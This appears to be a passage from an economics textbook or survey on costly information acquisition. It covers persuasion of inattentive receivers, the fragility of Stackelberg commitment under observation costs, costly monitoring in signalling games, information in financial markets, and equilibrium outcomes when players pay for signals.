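The judge in the last section saw the prosecutor's evidence for free and had no other source. Learning can be costly for her in two ways. It may take effort and attention to absorb what the prosecutor discloses, as with a long report, so she can learn at most what it contains and often learns less. Or she may see his evidence for free and then pay for an inquiry of her own, so she learns at least what he discloses. The two cases have different theories and often opposite results.

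### Helping someone by telling him less

When attention is costly, even a sender who wants the receiver to decide well may withhold information. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study a sender who cares about the receiver's decision but not about the effort it takes. They prove that full disclosure is always optimal for this sender when there are two states, but not always when there are more. A sender who also cared about the effort would disclose everything and let the receiver ignore what wasn't worth reading.

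With two states, the receiver chooses only how sure to become. The sender can make him less sure by hiding evidence, but can't redirect his attention, because there is only one distinction to learn. With three states, the receiver also chooses which distinctions to learn, and they may not be the ones the sender wants him to learn.

In *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), a teacher prepares a student for an exam where the right answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can write any number from −1 to 1 and loses the squared distance from the right answer. His attention cost is the residual-variance cost from earlier, κ times the expected squared distance between his prior and his posterior. Suppose the three answers are equally likely and κ is 0.744.

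If the teacher discloses everything, the student learns only whether each answer leans true or false. He groups half of the uncertain questions with the true ones and half with the false ones, and writes 2/3 or −2/3. His expected loss is 2/9.

Suppose the teacher now presents one in six of the true answers, and one in six of the false ones, as uncertain. The student can no longer learn the lean as precisely, and paying full attention becomes just as good for him as skimming. If he pays full attention, he answers 5/9 of the questions perfectly. On the rest he writes 0, which is right three times in four, so his expected loss falls to 1/9. The teacher's change improves his marks but leaves him worse off overall, because his attention cost rises from 0.17 to 0.36.

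What the teacher should hide depends on the cost:

- If κ is at most 0.5, she should disclose everything.
- Up to 6/7, she should downplay, presenting some true and false answers as uncertain.
- Between 6/7 and 1.5, she should exaggerate, for example by presenting every uncertain answer as false.
- Between 1.5 and 2, she should present some uncertain answers as true and the others as false.
- Above 2, the student learns nothing whatever she does.

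These cut-offs depend on the quadratic formula, and the theorem about two states assumes a posterior-separable cost. One step in the argument holds for any cost, even one that isn't monotone. The teacher can always restrict herself to disclosures that the student absorbs in full. If he would choose some garbling of a richer disclosure, he would also choose it when she discloses only that garbling, because all his remaining options were available before.

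### A judge who has to read the file

When the sender and receiver disagree, the effort of learning can protect the receiver. If reading the file took no effort, the prosecutor's best investigation would leave the judge no better off than no investigation. If reading takes any effort, she won't read that file, so he has to choose an investigation that is useful enough to her to justify the effort.

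Suppose her cost is k times the expected squared change in her probability of guilt, and the prior is 0.3. She gains 1 from a right verdict. The prosecutor's best investigation is then:

| k | Posterior at conviction | Posterior at acquittal | Convictions | Right verdicts | Judge's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 60% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 0.36 | 0.56 | 0 | 54% | 76% | 0.73 |
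| 0.64 | 0.63 | 0 | 48% | 82% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 37% | 85% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 11% | 74% | 0.70 |

The judge does best when k is about 0.8. If reading is nearly free, she reads almost anything, and the prosecutor can give her almost nothing. If reading is very costly, she learns little. Dong Wei showed in 2020 that, with two states and two actions, a receiver's payoff can rise as attention gets costlier.

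In both examples so far, the receiver's cost comes from learning about the state. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019), the receiver instead incurs an entropy cost to find out which message the sender has sent. Reading a report of a coin flip is then costly even though the flip has nothing to do with the state, so the sender's wording matters as well as what he reveals. This model suits someone reading a web page or a contract, while the teacher's model suits someone working through data. UCLA's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* illustrates it with an online retailer that chooses what to display, knowing that shoppers will skim.

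Bloedel and Segal find that a sender who shares the receiver's goals should send simple messages, which focus her attention and minimise mistakes, while a sender with different goals should send detailed ones and exploit her mistakes in reading them. Even a well-meaning sender gains from committing to a disclosure rule, because without that commitment he will exaggerate, presumably to make up for a half-attentive receiver discounting what she reads.

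Attention may also be closer to all-or-nothing. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024), the receiver gets the sender's information only if she makes a costly effort. The best policy in this model censors states that favour the sender.

### When the receiver can investigate for herself

Now suppose the judge sees the prosecutor's evidence for free and can then run her own costly inquiry. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) shows that there is an equilibrium in which she never inquires, but her option to do so changes what the prosecutor discloses. We can call a disclosure *learning-proof* if she chooses not to inquire after seeing it.

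Suppose the judge's inquiry has the entropy cost with λ = 0.72, the same as for the doctor earlier. She investigates whenever the probability she assigns to guilt is between 0.2 and 0.8, and stops when it reaches either value. If the prosecutor runs the investigation that was best when she had no other source, 60% of defendants reach her with a 0.5 probability of guilt. She investigates them all and convicts half, so the conviction rate is 30%. The prosecutor does better with evidence that moves her probability to either 0 or 0.8. She then has no reason to investigate further and convicts 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of defendants.

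The general argument is short:

1. Suppose that after some result from the sender, the receiver would go on to learn.
2. The sender can run her inquiry for her, since his information is free. He replaces that result with the posteriors she would have reached.
3. Under a posterior-separable cost with the same v at all priors, whether she wants to learn more depends only on her current belief and not on how she got there. She had chosen to stop at these posteriors, so she stops there now.
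4. She takes the same actions as before. The sender's payoff hasn't changed, and she has saved the cost of learning.

Because of step 4, the sender can limit himself to inducing beliefs at which the receiver wouldn't pay to learn more. Lowering the cost of learning shrinks this set of beliefs, so it never helps the sender.

Being able to investigate helps the judge. When she can't, 70% of her verdicts are right. At λ = 0.72, 92.5% are right, and she incurs no learning cost. If λ falls to 0.455, she won't convict without investigating unless her belief in guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor has to give her evidence that strong, so nearly 97% of her verdicts are right. Matysková and Montes prove that lower learning costs never hurt the receiver when there are two states and two actions, provided that the sender always gains from persuasion and certain ties don't arise.

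### When cheaper learning hurts

With more actions, the receiver can be worse off for having a better option that she never uses. In an example from the same paper, the state is −1 or 1 with equal chance, and the receiver chooses a whole number from −2 to 2. Both players want the number to have the same sign as the state, but the receiver wants it to be twice the state and the sender wants it to equal the state. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and the one that player wants.

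If the sender revealed the state, she would choose −2 or 2. He would rather keep her just unsure enough to choose −1 or 1. But a receiver who is nearly sure enough to go to the extreme may pay for a little more evidence to settle it. The cheaper this is, the more unsure he has to keep her. With the entropy cost:

| λ | Probability of state 1 after each result | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
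|---|---|---|---|
| She can't learn | 0.125 or 0.875 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.156 or 0.844 | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.208 or 0.792 | 2.67 | 0.83 |
| Below 5.997 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

As λ falls from infinity to 6, both the sender and the receiver become worse off. Just below 6, there is no belief at which the receiver would choose −1 or 1 without learning more, so the sender reveals everything and the receiver's loss drops to zero. Whether the receiver would want a slightly lower λ therefore depends on its current value. If the preferences are reversed, so that the receiver is the moderate one, the sender reveals the state at every λ and the cost of learning makes no difference.

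### How much of this survives with other costs?

Monotonicity alone isn't enough for the learning-proof result. Matysková and Montes give a counterexample in which the receiver can buy only one test, of fixed accuracy, for a fixed fee. If the judge can run test A once for almost nothing, the prosecutor can split defendants into one sixth whose probability of guilt is 0.8 and five sixths whose probability is 0.2. The judge convicts the first group without testing. She tests the second group and convicts the 32% who test positive, since a positive result raises their probability of guilt to one half. The conviction rate is 43%, compared with 37.5% if the prosecutor ensures she doesn't test.

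This cost is monotone if we give every informative garbling of test A the same fee and make everything else too costly to run. Step 3 fails because, after a positive result, the judge would like to run the test again but can't. If she could repeat it as often as she liked, she would stop only at beliefs where another run wasn't worth the fee, and the prosecutor could induce those beliefs himself.

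In the same example, the sender gains when the fee falls while he relies on the receiver's testing, so a lower cost of learning can help him. The argument also fails if the price of uncertainty drops as the receiver becomes better informed, because telling her what she would have learned may then make her want to learn more. Monotonicity alone still guarantees that the receiver never needs two different posteriors that lead to the same action, as in the prosecutor's problem.

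Sometimes the receiver gets outside information whether or not he pays for it. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender who repeatedly faces such receivers and doesn't know what the outside source reveals, so he has to infer its effect from how they act. Disclosing more doesn't stop them from getting the outside information.

### Keeping the listener in the room

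In all these models the sender chooses his experiment once. A salesperson talking to a customer has to produce evidence bit by bit, and the customer can leave at any moment. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021) models this in continuous time, with each side bearing a cost per unit of time during the pitch. The salesperson chooses at every moment what kind of evidence to look for, but can't commit to his future choices. Stronger evidence takes longer to arrive.

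Suppose the buyer gains 1 from the right decision and thinks there is a 30% chance that the product suits her. If information were free, the salesperson would copy the prosecutor and leave her belief at either 0% or 50%. She gains nothing from this information, so if listening has any cost, she walks out at once.

There is always an equilibrium in which the receiver leaves without listening, however small the cost of listening is. She expects to hear nothing worth her time. A salesperson who thinks she is about to leave will go for the quickest possible sale, using evidence just strong enough to bring her belief to 0.5. That evidence isn't worth waiting for, so she is right to leave.

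But if the buyer expects more information, she may get it. Suppose she plans to buy only when her belief that the product is suitable reaches 0.6. The salesperson looks for conclusive evidence against the product, and her belief rises a little every moment he finds none. If he continues until he finds such evidence or her belief reaches 0.6, she buys half the time and makes the right decision 80% of the time, compared with 70% if she leaves now. Let x be each side's cost for the average time it takes to prove that a suitable product is suitable. Listening then costs her about 0.88x, so she stays if x is below about 0.11.

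The receiver would buy at 0.5 if she expected no more information from the sender. But if he stops there, she thinks he is only pausing and waits for him to resume, so he gains nothing by stopping. Her expectation that he will continue therefore gives him a reason to continue, which makes the expectation correct.

This reasoning isn't specific to 0.6. Che and colleagues prove that for any target between 0.5 and 1 there is such an equilibrium once the cost is small enough. As the cost vanishes, the chance of a sale can be anything from 30%, which is full revelation, to 60%, the sender's optimum. It can also be zero, because an equilibrium in which the buyer leaves at once exists however small the cost is. It can't lie strictly between zero and 30%, because if she listens at all, the salesperson can look for conclusive evidence both ways, which earns him 30% of the value of a sale minus 2x.

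If the target is below about 0.943 and the salesperson has more at stake than the buyer, he uses only this slow method of ruling out problems. For higher targets, he may try for a rare, striking demonstration when the buyer's belief is far from the target, and her confidence falls as long as it doesn't happen.

These results don't rely on a posterior-separable cost. The limit on how much evidence the salesperson can produce per moment is measured by the gap between the two states' signal probabilities, which is the absolute-linear measure from earlier. That measure is monotone, and Che and colleagues note that no posterior-separable cost can generate it. They also argue that the same range of outcomes appears if evidence accumulates as a noisy drift instead of in sudden pieces, though they don't prove that this range appears for every monotone cost.

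The rules about who may stop the process matter more. In a 2019 model by Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, a regulator can act only after a company applies for approval, so she can't end the process early. Persuasion never collapses in this model, and the equilibrium is unique. In the version without commitment, the company can't pause without abandoning its project, so the regulator can wait for the evidence that suits her best.

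## How does a small cost of observing another player change the game?

Most of the players so far have incurred a cost to learn about a state that nature draws. A player can also incur a cost to learn what another player has done, as Ravid's inattentive buyer does when she studies the seller's offer. The other player then has to consider whether the first is looking.

### A leader and a follower

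Suppose two firms each choose between S, a large output, and C, a moderate one. S stands for Stackelberg, who modelled firms that choose in turn, and C for Cournot, who modelled firms that choose simultaneously. In each pair of payoffs, the leader's comes first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two players choose at the same time, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply to C is C, so both get 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees his choice for free, she does best by matching it, so he plays S and gets 5. Economists call his gain of 1 the *value of commitment*.

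Now suppose the follower has to pay ε, which is less than 1/2, to see the leader's move, and he can't tell whether she has looked. If she is certain that he plays S, she learns nothing by looking, so she plays S without looking. But then he would rather play C and get 6. If she is certain that he plays C, she plays C without looking, and C is his best reply. So C,C is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and the leader loses his whole advantage however small ε is.

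There are also two equilibria in which both players randomise. Let p be the probability that the leader plays S. The follower's expected payoffs are:

| Follower's choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Play S without looking | 3 − p |
| Play C without looking | 4 − 3p |
| Look and match | 4 − 2p − ε |

Looking is at least as good as playing S blindly if p is at most 1 − ε, and at least as good as playing C blindly if p is at least ε. As for the leader, S earns him 1 more than C if the follower looks, and 1 less if she doesn't. He is willing to randomise only if she looks exactly half the time. That leaves two possibilities:

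1. The leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S. He gets 5, as he would if looking were free, and she gets 2 + ε.
2. The leader plays S with probability ε. The follower looks half the time and otherwise plays C. He gets 4, and she gets 4 − 3ε.

In the first of these, the leader cheats just often enough to make checking on him worthwhile. The follower is better off when checking costs more, as Column was in the first section when the cost of information rose.

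### Is commitment fragile?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a follower who sees the leader's move for free, but with a small chance of error. If she is certain of his move, she attributes any contrary signal to error and ignores it. So when neither player randomises, the equilibria are those of the game in which both move at once. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, found the same result when the follower must bear a cost to observe the move.

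In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens argued that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small, and they proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it. In the game above, if the signal is wrong 1% of the time, the leader plays S with probability 0.99. The follower always plays S after seeing S, and plays S 49% of the time after seeing C. The leader's expected payoff is 4.99.

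The reply works less well when the leader can choose from a continuous range of outputs. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their total output. With free observation, the leader produces 1/2 and earns 1/8. If the follower has to pay to look, and does so with some probability, the leader's expected profit is a smooth curve with a single peak, so he chooses one output for certain. The follower can work out what it is, so she doesn't pay, and both firms earn the Cournot profit of 1/9. *The Fragility of Commitment*, a later paper by Várdy and John Morgan, finds the same result in many standard games, where a small cost of looking makes equilibrium payoffs identical to those when the leader's move can't be seen at all.

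The effect also depends on what the follower can observe. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) compares a contest, where the follower can pay to see the leader's effort, with a tournament, where she can pay to see how effective that effort was. Commitment loses its value in the contest but keeps it in the tournament if the cost of observing is small enough, because luck makes the effectiveness of the leader's effort unpredictable even when the follower knows his strategy. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the follower in a contest chooses how precise a signal to buy, and there is a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

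The fragility results require the follower to be certain about the leader. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object that a real follower always has some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so looking is worth something to her. In the two-firm table, suppose 5% of leaders always play S, another 5% always play C, and looking costs less than 0.05. The follower then gains from looking whatever the other 90% do. In the only equilibrium, she always looks and the other 90% all play S. *The Fragility of Commitment* likewise finds that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes.

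Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim with students in Berlin, using payoffs that give the same equilibrium probabilities as the game above. Twenty leaders in each treatment played five rounds, each time with a new partner. With 1% noise, 13 of them chose S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. So play moved towards the Stackelberg outcome, but followers did not randomise as the mixed equilibrium requires. With 1% noise, followers who saw C played C in 14 of 18 cases, whereas the equilibrium predicts about half. Most followers believed the signal, which was sensible as long as some leaders were playing C.

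### When neither player wants to be predictable

Some games have only mixed equilibria, so neither player can be certain of the other's move, and looking has value from the start. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) studies a player who pays for a chance of seeing her opponent's actual move. In one example, he picks one of two options and she tries to match it. If she succeeds, she wins 1 from him on the first option and 2 on the second. Without information, each picks the first option two thirds of the time, and she wins 2/3 on average.

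Seeing his move would raise her expected winnings to 4/3. If paying x gives her a √x chance of seeing it, she pays 1/9 and sees it a third of the time. His strategy stays the same. When she doesn't see his move, she now picks the first option with probability 5/6. Her expected payoff after the cost is 7/9.

If the same payment buys twice the chance of seeing his choice, she buys a chance of one half, always picks the first option when she sees nothing, and nets 15/16. He plays the first option, where he has less to lose, seven times in eight. If the price falls further, she still buys a chance of one half, and he plays the first option even more often.

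### Threats that nobody pays to carry out

In a *signalling game*, the player who moves first knows something the second player doesn't. In the standard example, from In-Koo Cho and David Kreps (1987), Ann chooses between beer and quiche for breakfast. Ann is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp otherwise. She prefers beer if she is surly and quiche if she is a wimp. Bob then decides whether to fight her, and he wants to fight only a wimp. Ann gains 1 from her favourite breakfast and 2 from avoiding a fight.

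If Bob sees the breakfast for free, there are equilibria in which both types have beer and others in which both have quiche. The quiche equilibria survive because Bob would fight anyone who had beer, believing she is probably a wimp. Nobody has beer in these equilibria, so Bayes' rule doesn't restrict his belief about someone who does. Game theorists have proposed many restrictions on such beliefs. Cho and Kreps's own *intuitive criterion* rules out the quiche equilibria, because a wimp who can have quiche without a fight has no reason to switch to beer.

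Denti (2021), in *Costly monitoring in signaling games*, removes the problem by making it costly for Bob to learn what Ann ate. He assumes that the cost is strictly monotone, that it depends only on the experiment, and that Bob can always choose a less informative experiment. Suppose Bob's experiment has a signal that appears only after something Ann never does. He could replace that signal with one he expects. The new experiment is a garbling that loses information, so it costs strictly less, and Bob's results are the same as long as Ann plays as expected. His best experiment therefore has no such signal. If Ann does something unexpected, Bob still sees a signal he expected and interprets it in the usual way.

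So the outcomes of Nash equilibria are the same whatever restrictions one puts on beliefs after unexpected moves. All of Denti's assumptions matter here:

- If the cost were monotone but not strictly so, Bob might keep the useless signal because dropping it saves nothing.
- Under the entropy cost, watching for a move that nobody expects is free, which is what allowed Ravid's buyer to make her threats.
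- If Bob could see only everything or nothing, he might buy a full view to distinguish two breakfasts that Ann does eat, and would then also notice a third that she never eats.

A small cost of observing Ann's choice eliminates the quiche equilibria. Surly Ann chooses quiche only if a fight is more likely after beer than after quiche. The wimp then strictly prefers quiche, so only surly Ann ever has beer. Evidence of beer should therefore make Bob less willing to fight, and he would not incur a cost to gather evidence and then fight more often when it points to beer.

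Suppose Bob gains 1 from the right decision and can learn what Ann had for breakfast at a price c below 0.1. Surly Ann always has beer. Wimpy Ann must randomize, because if she always had beer, Bob wouldn't look and she would switch to quiche, and if she always had quiche, he would always look and she would switch to beer. In equilibrium, she has quiche with probability 10c, and Bob looks half the time and fights if he finds quiche. As c shrinks, this approaches the equilibrium in which both types have beer, which the intuitive criterion also selects.

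The two approaches can give different results. In a game from Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel (1987), a defendant who knows whether she is guilty offers the plaintiff a settlement of 3 or 5. A trial would cost her 11 if she is guilty and 6 if she is innocent. In one equilibrium, everyone offers 5 because the plaintiff would reject 3. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, but Denti shows that it doesn't survive costly monitoring. The plaintiff will monitor offers and reject low ones only if some guilty defendants make them. But if a guilty defendant is willing to risk a low offer, an innocent one strictly prefers to, because a trial would cost her less. All innocent defendants would then offer 3, so nearly everyone can't be offering 5.

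Costly monitoring removes only the threats that require looking. If the receiver's best action without information also deters the sender from deviating, the equilibrium survives, even if the intuitive criterion rejects it. Costly monitoring can also restore equilibria that free observation eliminates. In the game between the two firms, C,C depends on the follower playing C whatever the leader does. With free observation this isn't credible, because she would see S and match it. If looking is costly, she doesn't look, so she never has to decide how to respond to S.

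Denti leaves open whether every signalling game has an equilibrium that is fully rational after every move and also survives small monitoring costs. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) argues that, when monitoring costs are small enough, an equilibrium in which all types of sender do the same thing survives nearly unchanged if its *index* is not zero. The index is a whole number from topology. If it isn't zero, no small change to the payoffs can make the equilibrium disappear.

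### Prices that reveal too much

Traders in a financial market can learn what others know without looking at them individually, because the price reflects everyone's orders. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) points out that this creates a paradox. If the price fully reveals what informed traders know, anyone can read it for free, so nobody pays to find out what a share is worth. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and a single trader who did pay could make a large profit. Neither situation is an equilibrium when information is costly but worth having.

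Their solution is a price that reveals information only partially, which leaves the informed traders with enough profit to cover their costs. In their model, the supply of shares varies at random, so a high price can mean either good news or few shares for sale. Traders buy information until it is worth exactly its cost to the next buyer. If a is a trader's aversion to risk and c is the cost of information, this happens when

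variance of the share's value given the price / variance given the information = e<sup>2ac</sup>.

If ac is 0.1, for example, uninformed traders who see the price face 22% more variance than informed ones. The randomness of supply doesn't affect this gap, because when supply becomes more erratic, more traders pay for information until the price is as informative as before.

In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, a single informed trader trades alongside *noise traders*, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value. Market makers see only the total orders and set the price equal to the share's expected value given that total. *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (Viswanathan and Xing, 2026) lets the informed trader first choose any experiment about the share's value, at an entropy cost of λ per unit.

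When trading is continuous, the price reaches the informed trader's estimate by the close, so it reveals everything she has learned. This doesn't bring back the paradox, because she profits by trading before the price gets there.

If the value is normally distributed, she does best with a normally distributed signal. Let ξ be the share of the value's variance that the signal explains, and M the profit that she could make if she knew the value exactly. She maximises

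M√ξ − (λ/2) log [1/(1 − ξ)],

and the best ξ satisfies (1 − ξ)/√ξ = λ/M. If λ equals M, she learns enough to explain 38% of the variance. Halving λ raises this to 61%, and doubling it lowers it to 17%. She always buys some information, because a first small amount adds far more to her profit than to her cost.

M is proportional to the volatility of the noise traders' orders, so doubling this volatility has the same effect on ξ as halving λ. With more noise, the informed trader can hide better and therefore learns more, which makes the closing price more accurate. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, extra noise does not change the accuracy of the price.

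The trader's signals also differ from those in the persuasion models, where one signal per action is enough. Suppose a share will be worth either 0 or 100. Every estimate between 0 and 100 calls for its own way of trading, so she does best with a signal that can leave her at any of them, rather than one with only two results, "buy" and "sell". Viswanathan and Xing show that all continuous signals give her the same profit and the same distribution of estimates if she uses them optimally.

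When information costs little, most of the informed trader's estimates lie close to 0 or 100, and the market makers learn a lot from her aggressive orders. As the cost rises, her estimates gather around 50, and their distribution becomes more like the bell curve of the noise traders' orders.

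## Which outcomes and payoffs can arise when all players pay for information?

Many of the results so far depend on the exact cost function, which an analyst rarely knows. Denti and Ravid look for predictions that don't require knowing it. They take a game's payoffs as known, assume learning is flexible and costs are strictly monotone, and work out everything that could happen in equilibrium. Learning is *flexible* if a player who can run some experiment can also run any less informative one.

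Players in this model can learn about the state and also about things that don't affect payoffs, such as rumours. Two people who read newspapers with the same slant can therefore have correlated signals. Nature draws the state and these other things from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't matter here whether costs depend on the prior.

### Information that players simply have

The benchmark is a game in which everyone's information is fixed and free. Suppose two friends each choose Left or Right, and each gets 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. There is no unknown state. An *outcome* is the joint probability distribution of the state and all players' actions, and here is one:

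| | Friend 2: Left | Friend 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Friend 1: Left | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Friend 1: Right | 1/6 | 1/6 |

We can test whether this outcome could arise by imagining a mediator who draws one of the four cells with these probabilities and privately tells each friend her part. A friend who hears "Left" thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the other also heard "Left", so she is happy to comply. If she hears "Right", she thinks the other is equally likely to have heard "Left" or "Right", so she is willing to comply.

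Economists call this willingness *obedience*. An outcome p is obedient if, for every player i, every action a<sub>i</sub> and every alternative b<sub>i</sub>,

Σ p(a, θ) × [u<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, others' actions, θ) − u<sub>i</sub>(b<sub>i</sub>, others' actions, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the others' actions and the state θ. An obedient outcome is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium and the Comparison of Information Structures in Games*, showed that these are exactly the outcomes that some fixed information could produce. If players respond optimally to their signals, each is also willing to follow a mediator who tells her only which action her signal leads to. Conversely, a mediator's recommendations are themselves signals. The conditions are linear in p, so a computer can find the best or worst such outcome by linear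 programming.

### Paying for a recommendation

Now suppose the friends have to pay for their signals. A friend who hears "Right" loses nothing by going Left, so Left is a best response to both recommendations. If she always goes Left, she matches the other friend two thirds of the time, as often as she does by obeying. She would not pay to tell the recommendations apart, so this outcome can't arise if information is costly.

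Denti and Ravid call the missing condition *separation*. An outcome is separated if two recommendations that give a player different beliefs about the state and the others' actions never share a best response. For example, the outcome in which both friends go Left half the time and both go Right otherwise is separated, because each recommendation has only one best response.

In a separated outcome, recommendations can share best responses if they leave a player with the same belief. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability and is indifferent between them. Her choice is independent of her opponent's, so both recommendations leave her with the same belief. She incurs no information cost, and the outcome is separated.

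### The theorem

When information is given, a player's payoff depends only on the outcome, but when information is costly, it also depends on what she paid. Her payoff after costs is at least her *uninformed value*, the most she could get by always choosing one action while the others behave as before, and at most her *gross value*, her expected payoff before costs. When the friends coordinate perfectly on Left or Right with equal chance, each has an uninformed value of 0 and a gross value of 1.

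Theorem 1 in Denti and Ravid is that an outcome and a list of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, for some flexible learning and strictly monotone costs, if and only if

- the outcome is obedient and separated, and
- each player's payoff is at least her uninformed value and strictly below her gross value, unless the two are equal, in which case she gets exactly that.

Each condition follows from a different assumption about what players can do:

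1. A player can change her action without changing her experiment. If she preferred some other action after a signal, she would take it, so the outcome must be obedient.
2. A player can merge two signals into one. Flexibility makes the merged experiment available, and strict monotonicity makes it cheaper if the two signals led to different beliefs. The others can't see the change, because acquisition is covert, so they behave as before. If one action were a best response to both signals, she would save money and lose nothing. The outcome must therefore be separated.
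3. A player can learn nothing for free and stick to one action. Her payoff is therefore at least her uninformed value.
4. Costs are never negative, so her payoff is at most her gross value. If her gross value is higher than her uninformed value, she must be learning something, which costs more than learning nothing. Her payoff is then strictly below her gross value.

The second step fails without flexibility or strict monotonicity. If a friend's only possible experiment were to observe the mediator's recommendation for free, the first outcome would be possible again.

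Denti and Ravid prove the converse by constructing the costs, extending Denti's earlier work on signalling games with a single learner. They first pool any recommendations that leave a player with the same belief. Nature then draws the state and one pooled recommendation for each player. Each player can buy only an experiment that reveals her own pooled recommendation, or any garbling of that experiment.

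Any strictly less informative garbling of the full experiment sometimes merges recommendations that have no best response in common, so it is worth strictly less to the player. Prices can therefore rise strictly with informativeness while the full experiment remains her best purchase. The full experiment's price can be any fraction of the difference between her expected payoff with it, before paying, and her best expected payoff without information, up to the whole difference.

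A separated outcome always exists, because the game has a Nash equilibrium even when nobody can learn anything, and the theorem implies that the outcome of this equilibrium is separated.

### Two investors

Suppose two investors can each back a dam, back a bridge, or put their money in the market. The dam and the bridge are equally likely to be the better project. A project goes ahead only if both investors back it, and each then earns 2 if it is the better project and 1 if it is the worse one. Otherwise, both earn 0.

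Suppose the two investors toss a coin. On heads both choose the market, and on tails both back the better project. This is obedient, because an investor who knows that the other is in the market can't earn more than 0. But it isn't separated, because she could just as well back the dam when the other is in the market. The dam is then a best response both to "market" and to "dam", so she won't pay to find out which of the two situations she is in.

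An outcome in which the investors sometimes use the market and sometimes back projects is not separated. An investor is willing to choose the market only if she is sure that the other is choosing it too, and then every action is a best response. This leaves only outcomes in which both always choose the market or neither ever does. With given information, each investor's average payoff can be anything from 0 to 2. Separation rules out gross values above 0 and up to 0.6, because these can arise only if the investors sometimes use the market or are indifferent about which project to back.

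Suppose the market's return is now cut to just below 0. Any project is then better than the market, whatever the other investor does, so nobody uses the market. If information is given, neither investor can average less than 0.6. Let s be the chance that they back different projects. They earn at least 1 whenever they agree, so their average payoff is at least 1 − s. If one investor always did the opposite of her recommendation while the other's behaviour stayed fixed, she would match the other exactly when they would have split. The payoff from doing this, averaged across the two investors, is 1.5s, so they follow their recommendations only if their average payoff is at least 1.5s. The lowest payoff that meets both conditions is 0.6, at s = 0.4. In this worst case, the investors both back the worse project 60% of the time and split otherwise.

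If information is acquired, the worst-case payoff is 0.5. It arises in a different outcome, in which both investors always back the worse project. Each investor's gross value is 1 because she always matches the other. If she learned nothing, she would match half the time, so her uninformed value is 0.5. The uninformed value can't be lower in any outcome, because the payoffs from always backing the dam and always backing the bridge add up to at least 1, so the larger of the two is at least 0.5.

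One cost function that leads to this case is λ times the standard deviation of the investor's posterior probability that the dam is better. This cost is strictly monotone, since spreading out the posteriors raises their variance. An investor who expects the other to back the worse project earns 0.5 plus the average distance between her posterior and one half. That distance is never more than the standard deviation, and the two are equal if she learns the state for certain. So for λ below 1 she buys full information, pays λ/2, and keeps 1 − λ/2. As λ rises to 1, her payoff falls from just under 1 to 0.5, which are the bounds in Theorem 1. At λ = 1, each investor pays the full value of the information to learn which project is worse, because she expects the other to back it.

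### How often separation matters

If the market's return in the investors' original game is raised slightly above 0, an investor who expects the other to be in the market strictly prefers the market, so the coin-toss outcome becomes separated. If the return is slightly below 0, nobody uses the market, so there is no such outcome to rule out.

Denti and Ravid prove that this is typical. Once the players, their actions, the states and the prior are fixed, a list of payoffs determines the game. The investors' game has 36 payoffs, one for each combination of player, action pair and state. A statement holds for *generic* payoffs if the set of lists for which it fails, together with its limit points, has zero volume. Theorem 2 shows that, for generic payoffs, every Bayes correlated equilibrium has separated ones arbitrarily close to it.

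The investors' game with the lower market return shows how a separated outcome can be arbitrarily close to one that isn't separated. The outcome that gives each investor 0.6 isn't separated, because both projects are best responses to every recommendation. If the mediator instead recommends the better project to both investors one time in a thousand, and otherwise does as before, each investor strictly prefers to follow her recommendation. The new outcome is therefore separated.

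For a single decision maker, this trick nearly always works, because ties in her payoffs are rare. With two or more players, ties can be unavoidable. For example, any game whose payoffs are close to those of matching pennies has only one correlated equilibrium, in which both players are indifferent. The proof therefore first shows that any Bayes correlated equilibrium becomes separated after some tiny change to the payoffs. It then uses algebraic geometry to show that, outside a set of games with zero volume, the separated outcomes of nearby games are close to separated outcomes of the original game.

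So an economist who sees how people act in a typical game can't tell whether they acquired their information or were given it, though their welfare can differ between the two cases. By Theorem 3, for generic payoffs, every list of payoffs that can arise with given information can also arise, at least approximately, with acquired information. The reverse fails for a set of games with positive volume if there are at least two states and at least two players have a choice of action.

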